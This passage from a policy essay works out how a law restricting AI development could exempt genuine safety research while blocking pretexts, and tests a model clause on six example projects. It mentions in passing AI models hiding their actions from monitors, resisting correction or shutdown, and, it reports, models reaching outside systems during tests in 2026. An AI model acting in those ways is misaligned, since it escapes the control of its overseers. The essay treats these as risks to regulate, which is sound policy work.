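Passing results to product teams is weaker evidence of a false claim, much like selling the whale meat. Honesty training helps more people if the company uses it in its products, and a law should not discourage that. Giving the product team the model before the safety team has tested it is more suspicious, as is letting the launch date determine when the safety study ends. Auditors could check for both in access logs and internal schedules.

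A lack of safety output is also a sign of a false claim, provided that output includes confidential reports to the regulator and findings that a method doesn't work. Otherwise the rule would punish people for honest failures. But a company that has used its exempt model for a year and can't show a single safety result should have to explain why.

The whaling case suggests some further signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

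| Sign | What an auditor might find | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The plan doesn't change when the work does | the company drops most of its safety tests but keeps the full training run | the tests are late, not cancelled |
| No cheaper method considered | no record of trying smaller or existing models | earlier published work already ruled them out |
| No end date | the exemption renews each year with the same aims | the project monitors a long-term trend |
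| Isolation | the company's own alignment researchers have never heard of the project | the material is dangerous to share |

None of these signs should be enough for a penalty on its own. Several together would justify an audit. The company should then have to explain the design using documents that predate the audit.

### Whether companies use safety to escape oversight

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies already use safety work to weaken regulation. They say a company can do this by arranging its technology so that an existing rule no longer seems to apply, or by using the technology to influence which rules governments write.

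Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that techniques for protecting privacy would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets. Yew and Judge point to companies that presented openly released models as vital to innovation and asked for exemptions. The EU AI Act now includes an exemption for such models. Yew and Judge also quote Dario Amodei, who argued in 2024 that the immaturity of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

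Yew and Judge's examples show that companies ask for exemptions when they can and describe their work in ways that help them qualify. The examples don't show how much safety research is a pretext, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. Evaluation really was immature in 2024, even if it suited Anthropic to mention it. Under a law that limited development, companies would be more tempted to describe their work as safety research, because the label would bring permission to train a model as well as a better reputation.

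Yew and Judge also distinguish a pretext, which depends on a hidden motive, from "washing", which exaggerates the good a practice does or conceals its harm. An auditor can often detect washing by comparing a company's claims with its results, so a law should penalise knowingly false statements about results as well as purpose.

The main argument against strict review is that it would drive safety work away. No country has such a system for AI, so there is no direct evidence, but similar fears have come up in other fields. The warnings that the biology policy could weaken preparation for outbreaks are only predictions. Katie Moussouris reported that security researchers had already censored themselves over the Wassenaar rules, though this is one person's testimony.

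An exemption is most likely to discourage safety research if getting it takes longer than getting ordinary permission. Suppose a company's licence already covers product experiments, but an alignment experiment needs a separate application to a board. The company's researchers will do more product experiments, or describe their alignment work as product development. The law should therefore never require more paperwork for safety research than for commercial work of the same size and danger.

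Relying on attestations and audits would also take less of teams' time. If a full review takes 60 hours of a team's time, reviewing 100 projects in advance takes 6,000 hours. If each team instead spends 2 hours on an attestation and the regulator audits 25 projects at 60 hours each, the total is 1,700 hours. The time saved would justify this approach for work like the feature study, but not for a new frontier-scale model, because an audit a year later might expose a false claim only after the company had used the model.

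## A draft exemption tested on six projects

No single test handles all six projects well. A size limit exempts the training redesign, and a publication rule lets a company qualify by choosing what to do with its results. An exemption therefore has to combine several tests, but drafters will find little wording to copy in existing texts.

### Wording in existing laws and drafts

Legal texts that exempt some AI work mostly identify it by purpose, institution or activity, and don't define safety research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta proposed in June 2026, relies on purpose. It would let companies exchange information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law if they did so "in good faith exclusively for a covered artificial intelligence security purpose". The table shows whether the company in project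 5 could do its honesty training if the exemption used this wording or that of four other texts.

| Text | Wording | Could the company do the training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | no, because it also wants a better product |
| U.S. House of Representatives, antitrust amendment | "exclusively" for an AI security purpose | no, for the same reason |
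| U.S. House of Representatives, July text of the FRONTIER Act | "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model | yes, but the training redesign would qualify too |
| New York's RAISE Act | "engaging in academic research" | no, because it is not a university |
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | "safety evaluations" and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General" | only if the director-general agreed |

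"Exclusively" makes sense in antitrust law, which aims to stop companies from using a legitimate meeting for another purpose, such as fixing prices. In research, it would exclude most of the safety work that companies do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves the most to an official's judgement. It defines twenty terms, including "AI hardware" and "training run", but not "safety evaluations".

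More useful guidance comes from the Institute for Law & AI, whose staff advised California on its policy for frontier models. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) distinguish a carve-out, which excludes a whole class from a law, from an exemption process, which frees particular cases that meet set criteria. In an exemption process, applicants can be presumed to qualify or asked for evidence, and the applicant, an outside certifier or a regulator can make the decision. The exemption can be permanent or temporary, depend on a formula or on a judgment about several factors, and take effect automatically or only after review.

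A drafter can make different choices for different kinds of research. The university group's feature study could qualify automatically on the group's own statement, while the project that tunes a model for hacking ability could have to submit evidence and get temporary approval from the regulator.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration, not taken from any bill or treaty. It is written for a hypothetical, broad law that requires a permit to train, modify or experiment on a general-purpose AI model, but not to write about one. A project that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still apply for an ordinary permit. The text in italics gives the reason for each part.

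1. This section lets people find and reduce the dangers of AI models without speeding up the growth of general capabilities. The regulator may change the numbers below only for that purpose. *A stated purpose limits what a regulator can do when it updates the rules.*
2. Anyone who signs an attestation may study or test a model, write tests, train a model to change how it behaves, or train a new model well below the frontier in order to study it. *An inspector can recognise these activities from records without judging anyone's motives.*
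3. The exemption does not cover a programme of work if experts would see at least a 5% chance of any result listed here. The regulator must publish a list of frontier models every three months. *Even a permitted activity can have large capability side effects.*
   - (a) a new general-purpose model at or near the frontier
   - (b) a gain of 5 points or more for a frontier model on the regulator's general capability tests
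   - (c) a cut of a tenth or more in the computation needed to train or run capable models
   - (d) a frontier model that is much better at hacking, at helping people build biological or chemical weapons, or at doing AI research without human supervision
   - (e) a frontier model that is better at hiding what it does from monitors, or at resisting correction or shutdown
4. If experts expect only (d) or (e), the programme may go ahead once the regulator has approved its plan for containing the model. *Safety teams sometimes have to create a dangerous ability in order to study it.*
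5. A programme that uses more than 10^23 FLOP for training in any twelve months needs approval. The total includes the text that models write for the training, and work by affiliates, contractors and anyone the organisation funds. *Otherwise a company could stay below the ceiling by dividing up the work.*
6. The organisation may not put a model, dataset or method from exempt work into a product, its own daily operations or a larger training run until the regulator has reviewed that use. *Most of the profit from a false claim would come from using the results later.*
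7. Researchers must contain a model in proportion to the harm it could do, report any contact it makes with a computer outside the test, and pay for damage. *The exemption lifts limits on research but not responsibility for accidents.*
8. If a listed result occurs or becomes likely, the team must stop and tell the regulator within two working days. A prompt report carries no penalty. *Experts will sometimes be wrong, and researchers who fear punishment may avoid looking.*
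9. The regulator must answer a request for a ruling or an approval of containment within ten working days, and publish its rulings without commercial secrets. *Teams need to know where they stand before they commit money and staff.*
10. Each year the regulator audits, at random, a quarter of programmes that use more than 10^21 FLOP and one in twenty of the rest. It may run its own tests on any model from exempt work, and it must fine knowingly false statements several times the gain. *People are more likely to sign honest attestations if somebody checks some of them.*
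11. The regulator reviews every number in this section every six months and may raise or lower it. *Fixed numbers go out of date quickly.*

The ceiling of 10^23 FLOP matches the limit that Scher and colleagues would put on retraining existing models. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, it allows about $100,000 of computing a year. The company in project 5 could do eight rounds of honesty training, at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP each, before it needed approval. For a longer series, the regulator could approve the whole programme and a set of small changes the company might make along the way. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the coalition's technical body would do the same for monitored training runs.

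A gain of 5 points is just above the 4-point margin of error of a 1,000-question test, so teams shouldn't often lose their exemption because of chance results. The 5% chance is more arbitrary. If 200 correctly classified exempt projects each had a 1% chance of producing a listed result, two would do so on average, which is why the exemption includes a duty to stop and report.

Weil and colleagues call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They point out that the final draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, provided for no updates except an adjustment for inflation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for updates, but it requires a review of the computation threshold only every two years, allows only increases and delays any change by at least 180 days. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a training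 run two and a half years from now could match one today that uses about 88 times as much computation (6^2.5 ≈ 88). After six months, the factor would be about 2.4.

An expiry date would be riskier than a regular review. If the exemption lapsed while the restrictions stayed, safety researchers would need a permit for everything.

### The six projects under each test

The size column uses the MIRI limits, the publication column requires public results, and the stage column follows the EU AI Act.

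| Project | Size | Expected result | Publication | Purpose and user | Stage | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature study | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt | not exempt, as the model is already released | exempt |
| 2. Training redesign | exempt | not exempt | exempt if published | not exempt if the company is honest about its purpose | exempt until sale or use | not exempt |
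| 3. Evaluation tasks | exempt | exempt unless use by others counts | exempt | exempt by purpose, but not if only universities qualify | not exempt for tests of released models | exempt |
| 4. Hacking-ability tuning | exempt | not exempt | exempt only if the company publishes dangerous material | exempt if the company is on an approved list | exempt before release | allowed once the regulator approves containment |
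| 5. Honesty training | needs approval | exempt if the expected capability gain is small | exempt if published | exempt if safety need only be the "primary" purpose | exempt until sale or use | exempt if the expected gain is under 5 points, with a review before sale |
| 6. Frontier-scale study | prohibited | not exempt | exempt if the company publishes the weights | possibly exempt if the purpose is sincere | exempt until sale or use | not exempt |

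The clause exempts the evaluator even if it publishes its tasks, because a developer who trains on them already needs a permit. Requiring the evaluator to keep its tasks private would better prevent developers from training on them. But the government would then be allowing the research only if the evaluator didn't publish the tasks, which would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

### The training redesign

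The best reason to exempt the redesign is that it might make models easier to understand. A model that learned from readable features could be easier to monitor than one trained the usual way, and companies may keep using opaque methods if the law makes readable ones harder to use. The redesign could also free computing power for safety work. The 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP saved on one frontier-scale run would be enough for 400 rounds of honesty training.

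However, the company doesn't have to spend the saving on safety and could just as easily use it to train a stronger model. The expected saving of a fifth is twice the limit in the clause, and the company started the project to make training faster, so the saving isn't a side effect.

The company should therefore need a permit. It could still use the exemption to test whether readable features make a model easier to monitor. For example, it could train two small models with the same amount of computation, one in the ordinary way and one with an already published method. If the second model were easier to monitor, the company would have a stronger application for a permit.

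### The hacking-ability tuning

If the company can't tune a copy of its model for hacking, it has to release the model without knowing the worst a criminal could do with it. A low score from a half-hearted test would be worse than no score, because people might rely on it.

The argument against an exemption is that a thief could use the tuned copy immediately. Even without a theft, the copy could reach outside systems during the test, as several companies' models did in 2026. After deleting the copy, the company would still have the training data and could use it to build a commercial hacking tool.

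The case for allowing the test is stronger, provided the containment works. The dangerous copy needs to exist for only a few days on a sealed network, while the released model may have millions of users. The company should begin with prompting and tools, which don't change the model's parameters. If the model exploits nineteen of twenty planted flaws with those alone, tuning it would reveal little more and the company could skip it.

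Another safeguard would be to have the government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act do the tuning themselves, which would make it harder for the company to reuse the data. But some government agencies have their own uses for a model that is good at hacking, so the duty to delete the copy should apply to them too.

### The frontier-scale alignment study

Some alignment problems may appear only in the largest models. If a slowdown lasts for years, someone will eventually have to train a stronger model to find out whether the limits can be relaxed. It would be better for a safety team to do this under supervision than for a product team to do it in the first week after the limits end.

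But the exemption would give the company the model the law was meant to delay. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. In addition, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation could answer many of the same questions.

The study shouldn't be exempt, but it might deserve a permit if someone other than the company owned the model. A public body could pay for the training, keep the weights, and let the company's researchers study the model in a secure facility. At the prices MIRI uses, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $24 million. A government could afford that, though data, staff and failed attempts would add a lot.

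The company would get its answers but not a new product. It might still refuse, because it would have to show outsiders how it trains its models. That would be a legitimate reason, so a refusal wouldn't prove the study was a pretext.

### How a company's lawyer would attack the clause

The frontier-scale study uses 240 times the ceiling, so a company could try to qualify by describing it as 240 small projects. Part 5 prevents this by adding up the whole programme, including work by affiliates. The July text of the FRONTIER Act similarly combines affiliates' revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months and recalculates the total every month. A moving period like this stops a company from staying under a limit by splitting the work between December and January.

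The company could also spread the work across borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. To prevent this, their draft forbids any help with banned research, including funding and hosting. A domestic law can apply to the company and the people it pays, but not to an independent foreign laboratory that continues the work from a published paper.

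Distillation is harder to deal with. Weil and colleagues warn that distilled models can perform about as well as models trained with far more computation. A company could have its best existing model write the training data for a new one. The ceiling counts the computation used to write that data, but not the much larger amount used to train the older model. If experts expected the new model to come close to the frontier, part 3 would remove the exemption. If they underestimated it, the company would have to stop and report once it found out.

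**Relabelling a product team.** Renaming the team achieves little, because the clause doesn't depend on who does the work or why. A product team could claim the exemption for behaviour training, but part 6 would require a review before the result reached customers. The team could still learn what works and then apply for a permit to do it properly, but that modest head start is probably acceptable.

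Employees are the people most likely to notice a false label. Zvi's *RTFB* quotes a summary of a model AI law from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The law would protect people who report concerns as well as violations. Weil and colleagues also want to protect people who disclose risks to public safety even when nobody has broken a rule. An AI law should include this protection, because an employee may know that a project looks wrong without knowing whether it is illegal.

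A company could publish selectively, reporting that its model had become more honest but not that it had also become much better at coding. Part 10 lets the regulator test the model, which would expose the omission. A company could also avoid measuring capabilities so that it had no results to report. An audit would expose that too, but only a quarter of the larger programmes are audited in any given year.

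A company could also publish a method it had found in exempt work, then use it on the grounds that it is public knowledge. Lifting part 6 for published methods would let companies avoid the review by publishing, but keeping it would let every competitor with a permit use the method before the company that discovered it. A quick review for published methods would be a reasonable compromise, but it wouldn't stop competitors from using them, so publishing would still partly get around the review.

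**Someone could do the exempt study first and reuse the findings.** Part 6 covers models, data and methods, which all leave records, but it can't stop researchers from remembering what they learned. Someone who discovers in an exempt study that a certain kind of training data works unusually well will remember it when planning the next product or working for a competitor.

A company could separate its safety and product staff, but safety findings would then take longer to reach its products. The regulator could instead require permit applicants to list the exempt work their team did in the past two years. That would help with specific methods but not general insights, so this loophole would remain mostly open.

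### How a small safety group would attack it

Suppose a group of five people runs ten small projects a year. At two hours each, the attestations take 20 hours. If the regulator audited a quarter of the projects at 60 hours each, the group could expect another 150 hours of audits. The total of 170 hours is about a month of one person's work. If the regulator audited only one small project in twenty, the expected total would fall to 50 hours.

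The lower audit rate makes cheating easier. If an audit exposes 60% of false claims, a false claim about a small programme has only a 3% chance of discovery. That is acceptable for most small projects, since they can't do much harm, but less so for methods that make training more efficient. The redesign's eighty trials use about 10^22 FLOP in total, which puts them in the group that is audited more often, but another company might find a similar method with a tenth of the computation.

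A small group also couldn't pay for the damage from a serious accident, so it may want immunity from lawsuits. Weil and colleagues call safe harbours that limit liability "a risky bet" while it is still unclear how large the risks are and how to reduce them. They see insurance as a complement to liability, and a group might get cover through a partner university. But a group that can't find an insurer will have to choose safer experiments.

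The clause shouldn't cause much delay once it is in force, because most teams can start as soon as they have signed an attestation. The wait before it takes effect could be much longer. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If an exemption were among the later measures, an order could stop a safety team's work for a year and a half before the team could claim the exemption. The exemption should therefore take effect on the same day as the first restriction.

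An emergency order should be able to override the exemption if a model is out of control. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the power as "targeted" and meant for "a serious and immediate danger". The order should still let researchers examine a sealed copy of the model, since they may find out what went wrong.

The complaint about uncertainty is the hardest to answer. A two-person team can't easily judge whether experts would see a 4% or a 6% chance of a listed result. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even the ability to help with hacking and weapons. Results (d) and (e) depend on these judgements.

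The public list of frontier models helps, because a team that works only on smaller models can ignore (b), (d) and (e), as long as it doesn't expect to produce a frontier model. Published rulings would help too, but only after the first applicants had gone through the process.

For accidents, the clause requires people to report any contact with a computer outside the test, which leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "critical incident" would. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

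Stricter state laws could add to the uncertainty. A group with staff in three states might have to check three more laws, and the legal advice could easily cost more than the federal paperwork. States could avoid most of this by accepting the federal regulator's rulings for small projects.
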